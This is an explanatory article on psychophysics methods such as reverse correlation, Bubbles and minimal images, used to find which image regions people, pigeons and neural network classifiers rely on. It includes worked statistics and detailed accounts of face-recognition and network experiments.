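# Bubbles, reverse correlation and minimal images: finding the image evidence that people and neural networks use

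## What it means to ask which part of an image an observer uses

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how people's responses depend on the physical properties of what they see and hear. Since the 1990s, psychophysicists have developed several methods for finding which parts of an image a person uses to recognize what it shows. In each method, the experimenter repeatedly alters the image, by adding noise, covering most of it or cutting it down, and records the person's answer each time. Researchers who work on artificial neural networks (programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting a large set of numerical weights) do much the same to find out what in an image determines a network's output. Because the procedures are so similar, researchers can also compare the evidence that networks and people use.

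A person and a neural network may both correctly label a photograph of an eagle on a branch as "eagle" but use different parts of the image. The person may have used the hooked beak. The network may have used the pattern of the plumage, or the open sky behind the bird if most of the eagles in its training photographs had sky behind them. We can't tell from the correct labels alone which of these explanations is right.

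An observer here is anything that responds to the image, whether a person, an animal or a network. For example, Gibson, Wasserman and colleagues (2005) used Bubbles, which reveals random patches of a picture, to test pigeons that had learned to tell faces apart. The features the pigeons used overlapped with the ones people use.

The network in the example is an image classifier. It takes in the pixel values and computes one number for each label on a fixed list ("eagle", "teapot" and so on). A last step usually rescales the numbers so that they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Each label's number is its confidence score, and the label with the highest score counts as the network's answer. A score of 0.9 does not guarantee that the network is right nine times in ten on such pictures. The score is useful in experiments because it can fall from 0.9 to 0.6 while the answer stays "eagle",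 and the experimenter can detect the fall in a single run. A person gives only one word per picture, so the experimenter needs many presentations to discover that a change has made that word less likely.

An attribution map scores how much each part of the input contributed to a network's output, and is usually displayed as a heatmap over the picture. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) show how such a map can help and how it can mislead. They drew pictures of black line segments on grey, in which the main line either formed a closed contour or stayed open. People told the two classes apart 88 percent of the time, and ResNet-50, a standard classifier retrained for the task, got 99.95 percent right. Psychologists believe that people do this by following the line all the way round. The network may not have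 learned to do the same, because some changes of line width or colour reduced its accuracy almost to chance, while people still scored 90.5 percent when the lines were white.

To look for other ways to solve the task, Funke and colleagues trained BagNet, a network whose design limits it to patches of 33 by 33 pixels. It reached close to 90 percent accuracy. In its attribution map, the patches that counted most towards "open" often contained the loose end of a short line. The distracting lines in the training pictures were all longer than a patch, so a short line with a loose end indicated an open contour. This finding explains how BagNet solved the task but not how ResNet-50 did, since ResNet-50 did well on pictures with shorter distracting lines, where BagNet failed.

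### Why the experimenter changes the image

Asking people which part of an image they used is unreliable, because they may infer the answer instead of remembering it. Someone who says they recognized an eagle by its beak may be reporting what happened, or may be making a sensible guess from what they know about eagles. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, a paper on whether people can learn to introspect better, discusses the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's argument that anyone who claims people have access to a mental process must show that people's accurate reports did not come from this kind of inference. *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information* (Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin, 2001) goes further and claims that asking cannot work, because the information people use to recognize an object is not open to conscious experience, but it asserts this more than it argues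 for it.

Some reports are also wrong. In the experiment behind *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables*, participants attended to one of two objects, such as a face and a spiral, while a brain-computer interface decoded from their brain activity which one it was. A cue then indicated one of the objects, and on a quarter of the trials it indicated the wrong one. When participants' own preference had been weak, they were prone to accept the false cue, and with high confidence. Choosing between two whole objects is a coarser task than choosing between a beak and a wing, and the result does not make every report worthless. But an experimenter needs an independent measure to tell the good reports from the bad, and with such a measure has much less need for the reports.

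Eye tracking records where a person looks, but not what they do with the information there. Vinette, Gosselin and Schyns (2004) raise this objection in *Spatio-temporal dynamics of face recognition in a flash*, noting that a record of gaze has no link to performance, though they grant that the path of the eyes over a face correlates strongly with the regions that Bubbles picks out. By their figures, one fixation takes in an area of about 4 to 6 degrees of visual angle at full resolution, and the face pictures in their experiment were 5.72 degrees across. A single fixation could therefore cover most of the face, so its position would hardly show whether the person used the eyes or the mouth. Gaze also depends on things unrelated to the task. Arizpe, Kravitz and colleagues (2012), in *Start Position Strongly Influences Fixation Patterns during Face Processing*, varied where the eyes started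 and found that the later fixations changed with it. Eye tracking also can't be used on an ordinary image classifier, which has no eyes and takes in all the pixels at once.

To find out which part of an image an observer uses, the experimenter changes the image. If the beak of a bird is hidden on a random half of the presentations and the observer is right less often on those, then hiding the beak caused the difference, for the same reason that a randomized trial can show that a drug works. A part of the image that passes this test is called a diagnostic region for the task. The beak may be diagnostic for telling an eagle from a pigeon but useless for telling whether the bird is asleep. The procedure requires no theory of what the observer has in memory. Schyns, Bonnar and Gosselin (2002), in *Show me the features! Understanding recognition from the use of visual information*, consider this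 its main attraction, since nobody can observe a memory representation directly. The drawback is that every response is to an altered image.

### Available and used information

An image can hold information that an observer never uses. Suppose that all the eagle photographs in an experiment come from one photographer, whose lens darkens the corners. The dark corners then distinguish the eagles from the other birds, but most people will never notice them. Available information is anything in the stimuli that could help with the task, while used information is whatever affects the observer's answers. Experimenters measure the available information by calculating an ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of all the information in the stimuli.

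In the simplest task, the observer has to decide which of two known pictures lies under random noise. The ideal observer weights each pixel by how much the two pictures differ there, so pixels that are the same in both get zero weight.

People do not behave like this even on very simple pictures. Ahumada (2001), in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*, describes a 1996 experiment in which the picture showed two short lines side by side. The left line never moved. The right line was either level with it or one pixel higher, and the observer (Ahumada himself, over 1,600 trials) had to say which. An ideal observer would give weight only to the area of the right line, because nothing else changes, but Ahumada's answers depended on both lines. His explanation is that people are never quite sure where things are on the screen, so they have to compare one line with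 the other.

With faces, by contrast, people left useful information unused. Vinette and colleagues had ten people learn to identify ten faces, then built an ideal observer for the same photographs, adding noise until it scored 75 percent correct, as the people did. The ideal observer used the eyes, and the sides of the face even more. Most of the people used the eyes and made little use of the sides, although one of the ten relied mainly on points along the contour. Over 5,100 trials, the people got much better at the task by concentrating still more on the eyes. Vinette and colleagues suggest that the sides of the face may have been informative only in this particular set of photographs, in which case people who ignored them were following a habit that works well with other faces. Bonnar and colleagues likewise found only a partial correlation between what people used and what their ideal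 observer used when the task was to judge identity, sex or expression.

*Troubles with bubbles* (Murray and Gold, 2004) discusses a finer division proposed by the inventors of the Bubbles method. Represented information is what the observer is set to respond to, whether or not the picture contains it. Potent information is the overlap of represented and available information, the part that the picture contains and that helps. If the photograph cuts off the eagle's feet, the talons may be represented, but they are not available and so cannot be potent. Murray and Gold object that this scheme fails for tasks like Ahumada's. The fixed line carries no available information, yet seeing it helps a person answer correctly, so it would count as potent. The objection seems right, and more generally, a person may need a region that the ideal observer ignores.

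The calculation is also limited in practice because it needs an exact description of everything the observer might be shown. This is feasible for two lines or thirty photographs of faces, but nobody can write such a description for all possible photographs of eagles.

### Sufficient and necessary evidence

Suppose now that the eagle photograph clearly shows both the head and the talons, and that the observer can answer "eagle" from either one. Sufficient evidence is image content that supports the correct answer when shown alone, so the head and the talons are each sufficient. Necessary evidence is image content whose removal stops the observer from answering correctly. Neither the head nor the talons are necessary, because the observer fails only when both are hidden.

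An experimenter who hides one part of this photograph at a time will conclude that no part matters, while one who reveals one part at a time will conclude that two parts matter a great deal. Both findings are real, because either of those two parts is sufficient and neither is necessary. In a blurred and tightly cropped picture, both may be necessary and neither sufficient, because neither the curve of the beak nor the eye above it means anything without the other.

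Funke and colleagues point out that a neural network can reach high accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by using either shape or texture. High accuracy using one of these cues therefore does not show that the network needs it, much less that people use it.

Sufficiency also has to be judged from the rate of correct answers over many trials. Bonnar and colleagues treat a correct answer to a mostly covered face as a sign that the visible parts were sufficient, but in a task with two possible answers, a guess is right half the time.

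Even a complete list of sufficient and necessary parts doesn't show which part the observer uses when the whole picture is in view. Murray and Gold raise this problem for pictures with several redundant features. An observer may normally use one or two of them and ignore the rest. But when most of the picture is covered, the observer has to use whatever is showing, so over many trials all the features turn out to help. They cite a 1998 experiment by Schwartz, Bayer and Pelli, in which people identified faces by different regions depending on which regions were covered with noise. Much of the argument over these methods is about whether they find the evidence an observer does use or only evidence the observer can use, which is easier to find.

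### Three ways of changing the image

Adding noise leaves the whole picture in place. On each trial the experimenter adds a new random pattern of light and dark specks to it, and afterwards averages the patterns separately for each response. The difference between the averages is the classification image, which SPIE's *Classification images aid understanding of visual task performance and diagnosis* describes as a map of the weight the observer gave each pixel. If specks that darkened the tip of the beak tended to go with the answer "eagle", the tip of the beak had some influence. The task has to be hard enough that the noise sometimes changes the answer. Murray and Gold stress that the map contains every region that influences the answer, including those that push it the wrong way.

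One method shows the observer only random patches of a picture. A mask, which is a map of values from 0 to 1 that sets how much of the picture shows at each point, covers the picture except for a scatter of small windows with soft edges. Gosselin and Schyns (2001) introduced the method for people in *Bubbles* and named it after these windows. The windows are in different places on each trial, and the experimenter works out which places were open more often when the observer was right. The result therefore shows which parts of the picture help the observer answer correctly. If the observer is a network, the experimenter can use its confidence score instead of whether it was right or wrong, and the result is an attribution map.

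To find a minimal image, the experimenter crops or blurs a picture slightly, checks whether observers still recognize it, and repeats this until every further small reduction makes recognition fail. The result provides both kinds of evidence. The fragment as a whole is sufficient for recognition, and each strip that the experimenter could still remove is necessary, because no redundant feature is left to take its place. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) found that a minute change to a minimal image can have a drastic effect on whether people recognize the object.

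### Chronology

The noise method came first and began in hearing research. In 1965 Ahumada was a graduate student in a hearing laboratory and needed a thesis topic. His advisers suggested that he tape-record an experiment in which listeners tried to detect a tone in noise, and then look for features of the recordings that correlated with their answers. At first the tones were so faint that he could find no trace of them in the digitized tapes. He got a result after he narrowed the noise and played the same tape to the listeners repeatedly. By 1971 he and Lovell were generating the sounds by computer and could estimate how much each frequency weighed in a listener's judgement, including some frequencies that weighed against hearing the tone. The 1996 experiment with the two lines produced the first visual classification image from this work. *Classification images* (2011), a review, described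 the technique as a widely used tool of visual psychophysics.

Jalali and colleagues mention psychology studies from 1978 and 1988 that covered parts of a sporting scene, or cut the action short, to find out how expert players anticipate what comes next. The experimenters had to choose in advance what to cover, whereas Bubbles, introduced in 2001, made that choice at random.

Experiments that mask images to test networks date from the 2010s. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded how far the score for the correct label fell at each position. This tests for necessary evidence one patch at a time. In 2016, Ullman and colleagues published their minimal images and reported that computer models of the time recognized them less well than people did. In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks* (2019),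 Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix cropped pictures to find minimal images for the networks themselves. They found many pairs of regions that differed by a single row or column of pixels, where the network classified one region correctly and the other incorrectly.

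## Adding noise and averaging by response: reverse correlation

Ahumada's experiment with the two short lines is a simple example of the noise method. Its two signals are a picture with the right line level and a picture with it raised. On each trial, the computer picks one signal, adds a fresh field of white noise and displays the sum. White noise changes each pixel by an independent random number, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, so some pixels become lighter and others darker. The observer must answer "level" or "raised" even when the picture looks like only specks. The computer stores the noise field with the signal and the answer.

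After the last trial, the experimenter sorts the noise fields into four groups, according to the signal and the answer, and averages each group pixel by pixel. Let M(raised, "level") stand for the average noise on trials where the right line was raised and the observer answered "level", and likewise for the other three groups. The classification image C is then:

C = M(raised, "raised") + M(level, "raised") − M(raised, "level") − M(level, "level")

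A pixel has a positive value in C if lightening it tended to go with the answer "raised", whether or not that answer was correct. The averages include only the noise. If the experimenter instead sorted the whole pictures by answer alone and averaged them, the raised line would appear in the result merely because observers are right more often than wrong.

Neurophysiologists do much the same with a single nerve cell when they average the stimuli that came just before it fired. They call this reverse correlation, because it works backwards from the response to the stimulus, and psychologists use the name too.

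### Why the averages recover the template

What C measures depends on how the observer decides. In *Optimal methods for calculating classification images*, Murray, Bennett and Sekuler describe the usual model, in which the observer multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products, and answers "raised" if the total exceeds a criterion and "level" otherwise. The weights are called the template, and an observer who decides this way is called a linear observer. The model also allows for internal noise, which varies randomly from trial to trial within the observer and can change the answer to the same picture.

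Suppose the template is w, scaled so that its squared weights add up to one. Any noise field n then splits into two parts:

n = z × w + u

Here z is the total that the observer gets by applying the template to the noise, and u is the rest of the noise. Since u adds nothing to the observer's total, it can't affect the answer. In white Gaussian noise, u is also independent of z, so it averages to zero in each of the four groups. The average noise in each group is therefore the template multiplied by that group's average z.

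For a given signal, the average z is positive when the observer answered "raised" and negative when the observer answered "level". The formula adds the averages for "raised" and subtracts those for "level", so all four contribute in the same direction, and the expected value of C is a positive number times w. The experimenter learns the relative weights of the pixels, including which are negative, but not their absolute size. Murray and Gold point out that the only other thing to know about a linear observer is the strength of the internal noise.

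The four averages differ in clarity. By Ahumada's formula, the average z in a group is a × h / p in size, where p is the share of trials with that signal that received that answer, and h is the height of the standard bell curve at the point that cuts off a share p of its area. The factor a is 1 for an observer without internal noise and shrinks towards 0 as the internal noise grows. If the observer is right 75 percent of the time and has no internal noise, the formula gives about 0.42 for correct answers and 1.27 for errors. The noise has to outweigh the signal to cause an error, so the noise fields on error trials resemble the template more than those on correct trials.

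Ahumada noticed in his first maps that the error images looked clearer, so he combined averages instead of sums, which gives each error more weight than each correct answer. He admits that the choice was arbitrary at the time, but his later analysis showed that it was close to optimal. When one signal appears more often than the other, or produces more errors, its pair of averages should get more weight.

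A person may do worse than the ideal observer because their template differs from the ideal one or because their decisions contain internal noise, and the same model separates these two effects. In Ahumada's analysis, efficiency is the squared ratio of the person's sensitivity to the ideal observer's. It equals r² × a², where r is the correlation between the person's template and the ideal one, and a² is the share of the variance in the person's decisions that does not come from internal noise. If r is 0.7 and half the variance comes from internal noise, efficiency is 0.49 × 0.5, or about 25 percent. Experimenters can estimate the internal noise by showing the same noisy picture twice and counting how often the two answers agree.

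### How many trials a map takes

Each pixel usually has very little influence on the answer. If a linear observer has no internal noise, gives each answer half the time and puts equal weight on d pixels, each weight is 1/√d, because the squared weights add up to one. The average size of z is √(2/π), or about 0.8, so the correlation between the noise at one pixel and the answer is about 0.8/√d. For a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, that is about 0.0125.

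Over N trials, a pixel with no influence still shows a chance correlation of typical size 1/√N. A pixel's z-score is its measured correlation divided by this amount, so its expected value is 0.8 × √(N/d). An expected z-score of 3 requires about 14 trials per pixel, or about 58,000 trials for an image of 64 by 64 pixels. Murray and Gold's observers completed 1,200 to 1,500 trials in an hour-long session of a different experiment. At that rate, 58,000 trials would take one person about 39 to 48 hours.

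Real experiments need even more trials. When the signal is visible and 75 percent of answers are correct, the noise determines fewer of the responses, and about 91,000 trials are needed. Internal noise as strong as the external noise doubles that number. A z-score of 3 is also a lenient criterion for a whole map. If none of the 4,096 pixels mattered, about eleven would pass it by chance in either direction.

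The easiest remedy is to smooth the finished map. If neighbouring pixels have similar weights, averaging them keeps the signal and cancels much of the noise. Alternatively, the experimenter can make the noise coarse, so that all the pixels in a block become lighter or darker together. Dividing the picture into 8 by 8 blocks reduces d from 4,096 to 64, and about 900 trials are then enough. However, coarse noise loses fine detail. If a light line beside a dark line carries the information, their weights have opposite signs and cancel out in any block that covers both.

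When noise varies smoothly instead of in separate blocks, neighbouring pixels get similar noise values, so a pixel with no influence on the answer will still correlate with it if a neighbouring pixel has influence. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* describes the usual correction, which is to multiply each noise field by the inverse of the noise covariance before averaging.

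Experimenters can also reduce the number of trials by confining the noise to the region they care about. If the noise covers only the 400 pixels around a mouth, the calculation gives about 5,700 trials, but the map then can't show whether the observer was using the eyes. Fewer trials are also needed if the observer uses few pixels, since d counts only pixels that receive noise and have weight. Under the ideal assumptions, the 1,600 trials of the line experiment would be enough for about 110 equally weighted pixels, which is one reason such a small experiment could produce a readable map.

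### What people's maps contain

Ahumada smoothed that map and coloured only the weights that differed significantly from zero. The result was blurrier than the optics of the eye would predict, and he put this down to the same uncertainty about position that made him compare the two lines. The map didn't look like the output of a single striped filter, which some theories of the task proposed, although he did not test this statistically. Beard and Ahumada (1998) then tried to find out whether people judge the tilt between the lines or the position of each one. By Ahumada's own account, their maps fitted both explanations, since quite different mechanisms can produce the same pixel weights.

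A classification image can also show that noise in an empty part of the picture affects people's answers. Murray and Gold describe a 2000 experiment by Gold and colleagues with four dark discs, each with a notch cut out, at the corners of an imaginary square. When the notches face inwards, people see the edges of a square running across the gaps between the discs. Small rotations of the discs make this square look fat or thin, and the observers had to say which. The ideal observer would use only the straight edges of the notches, because nothing else differs between the two pictures. The observers' maps contained one or two whole vertical sides of the square, including the gaps. When all the notches faced the same way and the illusion disappeared, the observers used the edges of a single disc. Noise in a gap therefore affected their answers only when they saw an edge there.

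An experimenter can even leave out the signal. In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, Gosselin and Schyns (2003) showed people white noise, and the observers firmly believed that they saw the letter S in one experiment and a smile on a face in another. Reverse correlation then produced images of what the observers had been looking for. Without a signal there are only two groups of trials, so the map is the average noise after "yes" minus the average noise after "no". Any reliable structure in it has to come from the observer. The experimenter already knew that the observers were looking for an S, but could learn from the map what sort of S they had in mind, such as how large it was and where they expected it.

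*Internal surface representations approximated by reverse correlation* (Gosselin, Bacon and Mamassian, 2004) extended the method to depth. It used stereograms, pairs of dot patterns in which small differences between the two eyes' views create an impression of depth. Two observers each viewed 20,000 stereograms and reported whether a large plus sign stood out from the surface. The differences between the views were random, so no stereogram actually contained a plus sign.

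Experiments with noise alone typically require thousands of trials from each person, according to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*. Goffaux, Jacques and colleagues used far fewer when they asked sixteen people to detect a face in white noise, with 400 noise images of 32 by 43 pixels. They wanted to record people's brain activity during the task. By the calculation above, mapping all 1,376 pixels for one person would take about 19,000 trials.

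Mangini and Biederman (2004) laid the noise over a real face instead. Their abstract, reproduced in the Three-Toed Sloth blog post *There Are 52 Significant Differences Between Tom Cruise and John Travolta* (2004), describes three tasks: telling male from female faces, happy from unhappy faces, and Tom Cruise from John Travolta. Observers didn't know that the underlying face in each task was the same on every trial, midway between the two categories. The researchers subtracted the average noise for one answer from the average for the other. When they combined the noise with the underlying face, the results looked like excellent prototypes of the two categories.

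A base face of this kind cuts the number of trials from thousands to several hundred, but it makes the final pictures more persuasive than the data justify, because a photograph of a face still looks like a face after any faint pattern is added to it. The measurement is the map, which describes how this particular face would have to change to look happier or more like Tom Cruise.

In a later version of the method, people memorize a face and then repeatedly choose which of two faces generated by the experimenter looks more like it. Ueda (2025), in *Reverse correlation images and real faces*, uses a face-recognition network to examine the images from these choices, as a way to study a person's memory. Mapping the network itself requires averaging noise according to the network's own answers.

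### White noise and neural networks

A network can process a million noise images in minutes, and a standard classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, so fatigue and internal noise aren't problems. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) applied reverse correlation to networks that are now old and mostly small. Their simplest experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in the image, until it classified 99.2 percent of test digits correctly. Then they gave it a million white-noise images of 28 by 28 pixels and, for each label, averaged the images that received it.

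The averages for the digits 0 to 7 were easy to recognize. The network labelled most of the noise images "8". When Borji and Lin gave the averages back to the network, it classified all of them correctly except the 8, which it labelled "2". The maps began to resemble digits after about 10,000 images, close to the 11,000 trials that the earlier calculation gives for 784 pixels. The agreement is partly luck, because the calculation assumes two possible answers, not ten.

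To test how much information the maps held, Borji and Lin used them as templates, giving each test digit the label of the map that matched it best. This gave 25.8 percent correct, compared with 10 percent for guessing. They then did the same with logistic regression, a classifier that computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each label and so comes close to the linear observer. Its maps looked nothing like digits, yet matching test digits to them gave 47.6 percent correct.

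In the comparison with logistic regression, the maps that looked wrong held more of the information needed for the task. Looking like a digit is therefore a poor test of whether a map is accurate, and an even worse test of whether a network works like a person. This undermines Borji and Lin's suggestion that convolutional networks may extract features as human vision does, which they base on the networks' maps making sense to people.

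A better test is to plant evidence in the training images, so that the correct answer is known. Borji and Lin put a small cross of 3 by 3 pixels in the top left corner of half the zeros in the training set and relabelled those zeros as ones. The network learned to treat the cross as a sign of a one, and it got every zero wrong when all the zeros in a test set had the cross. Its white-noise maps showed strong activity in that corner. The method also revealed a patch planted in the top right corner of the eights, and another on pictures of birds labelled as cats in the training set. But each mark was small, decisive and always in the same place, which makes it about the easiest kind of evidence for this method to find.

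The method worked less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the maps from a million noise images did not resemble the objects, though matching photographs to these maps as templates still gave the right class 23.7 percent of the time. Borji and Lin also tried networks trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand labels, using noise they built from the typical components of CIFAR-10 photographs. For ResNet-152, template matching was right 0.18 percent of the time, against 0.1 percent by chance. The network had assigned none of the million noise images to 564 of the labels. DenseNet-201 assigned all million to just two labels.

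### Where the average misleads

The derivation of C works only if the observer adds up weighted pixels. A different observer might look for a line in the middle of the screen and answer "yes" whether the line is lighter or darker than the background. This observer says "yes" to a noise field that contains a light line and also to its exact negative. The two cancel in the average, so the map is blank in the middle of the screen even though the observer was looking there.

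For a linear observer, the four averages all have the same shape, so a mismatch between them suggests that the observer isn't linear. In his early hearing experiments, Ahumada found a mismatch that a single linear filter can't produce. On trials with a tone, the energy in a very narrow band of frequencies around the tone best predicted the listeners' ratings, but on trials with noise alone, the energy in a wider band predicted them better.

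Experimenters can look at pairs of pixels to recover some of the information lost in averaging. In the line example, the pixels in the middle of the screen tend to be light together or dark together on "yes" trials, even though each is light as often as dark. Neurophysiologists use this approach to study nerve cells and call it spike-triggered covariance. Borji and Lin left it for later work. The approach is demanding because a picture of 64 by 64 pixels has about 8.4 million such pairs, counting each pixel with itself.

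A different problem arises when the observer can recognize the target in many positions. Each "yes" may then depend on specks in a different place, so averaging blurs the template. This will affect a person searching for an S to some extent, and also a convolutional network, since it applies the same filters everywhere. Borji and Lin offer a related explanation for the difference between their datasets. The MNIST digits are all centred and similar in size, while the objects in CIFAR-10 photographs are less well aligned.

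Tjan and Nandy's remedy, outlined in *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise*, is to show a signal and analyse the noise from trials where the observer answered wrongly. The signal helps to hold the observer to one position. If position does not matter to the question, the experimenter can discard it. *Evidence for adjustable bandwidth orientation channels* reports classification images computed from the power spectrum of each noise field, which records how much fine or coarse striping the noise contains at each orientation but not where the stripes are. The resulting map shows which orientations influenced the answer, but not which part of the picture did.

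Networks pose another difficulty, because white noise resembles nothing in their training data. A person who sees only specks can say that nothing is there, but an ordinary classifier has to assign one of its labels. Its map for "eagle" therefore describes the noise that it labels "eagle", and it may use quite different features in photographs of eagles. The empty ImageNet labels suggest that this matters in practice, although Borji and Lin also used 32 by 32 pixel images on networks trained with 224 by 224 pixel images, which may explain part of the result.

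They tried to reduce the problem with noise that contained faint structure from the training images. When another network generated blurred, digit-like noise, about 100 images were enough for recognizable MNIST maps. But those maps may look like digits partly because the noise already did. On CIFAR-10, the structured noise gave maps that looked more like the objects, but template matching with them was 21.7 percent accurate, slightly less than with white noise.

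The labels a network gives to structured noise can also be badly unbalanced. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, the network gave one label to 484,047 of the million structured images and another to only three. Three images are too few to average into a reliable map. Bubbles avoids relying on the network's response to pure noise by keeping a real photograph in view and changing only how much of it shows, though Murray and Gold disagree with its inventors about whether it is a better probe than noise.

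## Revealing random patches to people: the Bubbles experiment

In a 2001 paper, Gosselin and Schyns studied how people recognize faces using Bubbles, a method that shows a picture through randomly placed windows. That same year, they and Bonnar used it in an experiment with three face tasks, which illustrates how the method works and the kind of results it gives.

Bonnar and colleagues recruited 45 students at the University of Glasgow and split them into three groups of fifteen. One group named the person in the photograph, another decided whether the face was male or female, and the third decided whether it was expressive. All three groups saw the same twenty grey photographs of five men and five women, each with a neutral and a happy expression. Everyone first studied printed copies with the names underneath until they could identify all the faces twice in a row without a mistake.

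### Building the picture and the map

The procedure starts by splitting each photograph into spatial-frequency bands. Any picture is a sum of striped patterns, some with a few broad stripes and others with many narrow ones. The spatial frequency of a pattern is the number of light-dark cycles across a given distance, here the width of the face. A band contains all the patterns within a range of frequencies. The low bands of a face contain the broad shading around the eyes and under the chin, and the high bands contain details such as eyelashes. Adding all the bands reproduces the original photograph.

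Bonnar and colleagues used six bands, each covering a doubling of frequency, up to 90 cycles per face. They left the lowest band always visible as a background, because an earlier study had found nothing in it that helped to identify a face. A grey mask with randomly placed bubbles covered each of the other five. The mask has a value of 1 at the centre of a bubble, where the band shows fully, and the value falls along a bell curve to about 0.61 at one standard deviation and 0.14 at two.

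A bubble has to be wide enough to show a few stripes of its band, so the lower bands need larger bubbles. Here each bubble showed about three stripes, or cycles, and its standard deviation ranged from 2.15 degrees of visual angle in the lowest masked band to 0.13 degrees in the highest, on a picture 5.72 degrees across. The higher bands had more bubbles, so each band showed roughly the same area of the face. The program then added the visible parts of all the bands together. On one trial a participant might see the left eye in sharp detail and the rest of the face as a few soft blurs, and on the next a sharp piece of cheek and a blurred mouth.

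During the experiment, the program adjusts the number of bubbles to hold accuracy at a target of 75 percent. If observers were right on every trial, or did no better than chance, the experimenter could learn nothing from comparing correct trials with errors. Observers needed an average of 33 bubbles to name the person, 20 to judge the sex and 15 to judge whether the face was expressive.

Those three numbers are hard to compare directly because guessing helps more in some tasks than in others. With ten names to choose from, a guess is right one time in ten, so someone who scores 75 percent must know the answer on about 72 percent of trials and guess on the rest. With two possible answers, they need to know it on only half the trials. Naming therefore needed more bubbles partly because 75 percent correct was harder to reach.

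To make the map, the experimenter adds up the masks from the correct trials, separately for each band, and divides the result by the sum of the masks from all trials:

P = (sum of masks on correct trials) / (sum of masks on all trials)

For each point, P is the observer's accuracy across trials, weighted by how visible the point was on each trial. A trial on which the point was half visible counts half as much as one on which it was fully visible. The division corrects for some points being visible more often than others by chance. If no part of the face mattered, P would be about 0.75 everywhere, so a point is diagnostic if its P is reliably above 0.75.

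Each participant completed two sessions of 500 trials without being told which answers were right. Bonnar and colleagues analysed only the second session, when everyone knew the faces and the task well. Five hundred trials is not much data for a map of one person. If a point is open on a tenth of the trials, its P is estimated from 50 trials and has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 50), or about 0.06, so a true value of 0.85 would be hard to tell from 0.75. Pooling all fifteen people in a group gives 750 trials for that point and a standard error of about 0.016. This calculation ignores differences between people, but it shows why the group map can be readable when the individual maps are not.

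Bonnar and colleagues built a confidence interval around the mean of each map and used a significance level of 0.01. This level is too lenient when applied to each point separately, just as a z-score threshold of 3 is too lenient for a noise map. Because each bubble reveals many neighbouring points together, the points that pass by chance also tend to form clumps, which can look like facial features. Dividing the significance level by the number of points would be too strict, since neighbouring points have nearly the same values and so aren't separate tests.

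Chauvin and colleagues (2005), in *Accurate statistical tests for smooth classification images*, accounted for the smoothness by using random field theory, which gives the probability that a smooth random surface will somewhere rise above a given height. The experimenter can test either the height of a single point or the area of a connected patch above some lower height. The point test is better at finding a small, strong region, and the patch test is better at finding a broad, weak one.

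Finally, Bonnar and colleagues multiplied the face by the regions that had passed the test to produce a picture of the information each group had used. These pictures are easy to read, but they don't show whether an absent region fell just short of the threshold or had no effect.

### What people and pigeons used

The three groups used different parts of the same photographs. Participants naming the person used the eyes and mouth in every band, and also the chin. Those judging expression used the mouth in every band and neither eye. Those judging sex used one eye, on the left of the picture, and did not use the finest details of the mouth. The nose mattered less than the eyes and mouth in all three tasks. Bonnar and colleagues connect the use of the left eye with earlier evidence that the right half of the brain, which receives the left side of the picture, is more involved in judging faces.

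All three groups saw the same photographs and differed only in the question they had to answer, so the differences between their maps can't come from the pictures. This is good evidence that the task determines which regions are diagnostic.

The groups differed most in the highest band, where people relied on the eyes, mouth and chin to name faces, the left eye to judge sex, and the mouth to judge expression. In the lowest band shown, the three maps looked very similar. The most useful band for naming was from 11.25 to 22.5 cycles per face, which agrees with earlier studies that found the best range somewhere between 8 and 32. For expression, it was the band below, from 5.62 to 11.25 cycles, which fits other evidence that people can still recognize a happy face from far away. People used both bands to judge sex.

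Bonnar and colleagues argue that this preference for fairly coarse information comes from the participants, not the method. If people had needed only the finest details, their accuracy would have fallen below 75 percent, and the program would have added bubbles until enough detail was showing. This rules out the possibility that the method made fine detail unavailable, but it doesn't show that people use the same bands when nothing covers the face.

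The ideal observer in this study stored the photographs in memory, applied the same bubbles to each of them, and gave the answer that went with the closest match. It received the average number of bubbles that people had needed, and the program added white noise until its accuracy also fell to 75 percent. Its map only partly matched the people's. Bonnar and colleagues conclude from this that people concentrate on the features they have learned to treat as useful, rather than simply using whatever varies most between the photographs. However, the ideal observer matched against 32 stored pictures, while people saw only 20. If the two sets differed, some of the disagreement between the maps may come from the pictures.

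Gibson and colleagues trained pigeons on two of these tasks, telling happy faces from neutral ones or men from women, and found that the birds used different features for each. Pigeons don't have a lifetime's practice with human faces, so the overlap between the features they use and the ones people use may partly reflect which parts of these photographs were most useful. Running an ideal observer on the same photographs could test that explanation.

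A later experiment by Gibson, Lazareva and colleagues made such a comparison with four simple shapes. Both people and pigeons relied on cotermination, which means that edges end at the same point, as they do at the corner of a box. Edges that meet in a solid object also meet in nearly every view of it, so cotermination reliably indicates shape in everyday life. In these pictures, though, other information was more useful to a computer model observer. The two species therefore can't have agreed simply because both used the best evidence in the pictures. Their agreement suggests that both already had a habit of relying on cotermination before the task.

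### Regions that work together and regions that replace each other

A map of P treats each region separately, so it can mislead if an observer combines them. In an invented example, a face has four regions, the eyes, mouth, nose and chin, and each is visible on a quarter of the trials, independently of the others. The observer's accuracy is 0.95 when the evidence they need is visible. Otherwise they guess between two possible answers, and their accuracy is 0.5.

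If only the eyes matter, accuracy is 0.95 on trials that show the eyes. A quarter of the trials that show the mouth also show the eyes, so accuracy on trials that show the mouth is 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.61. Accuracy over all trials is the same, so the experimenter can tell that the mouth made no difference.

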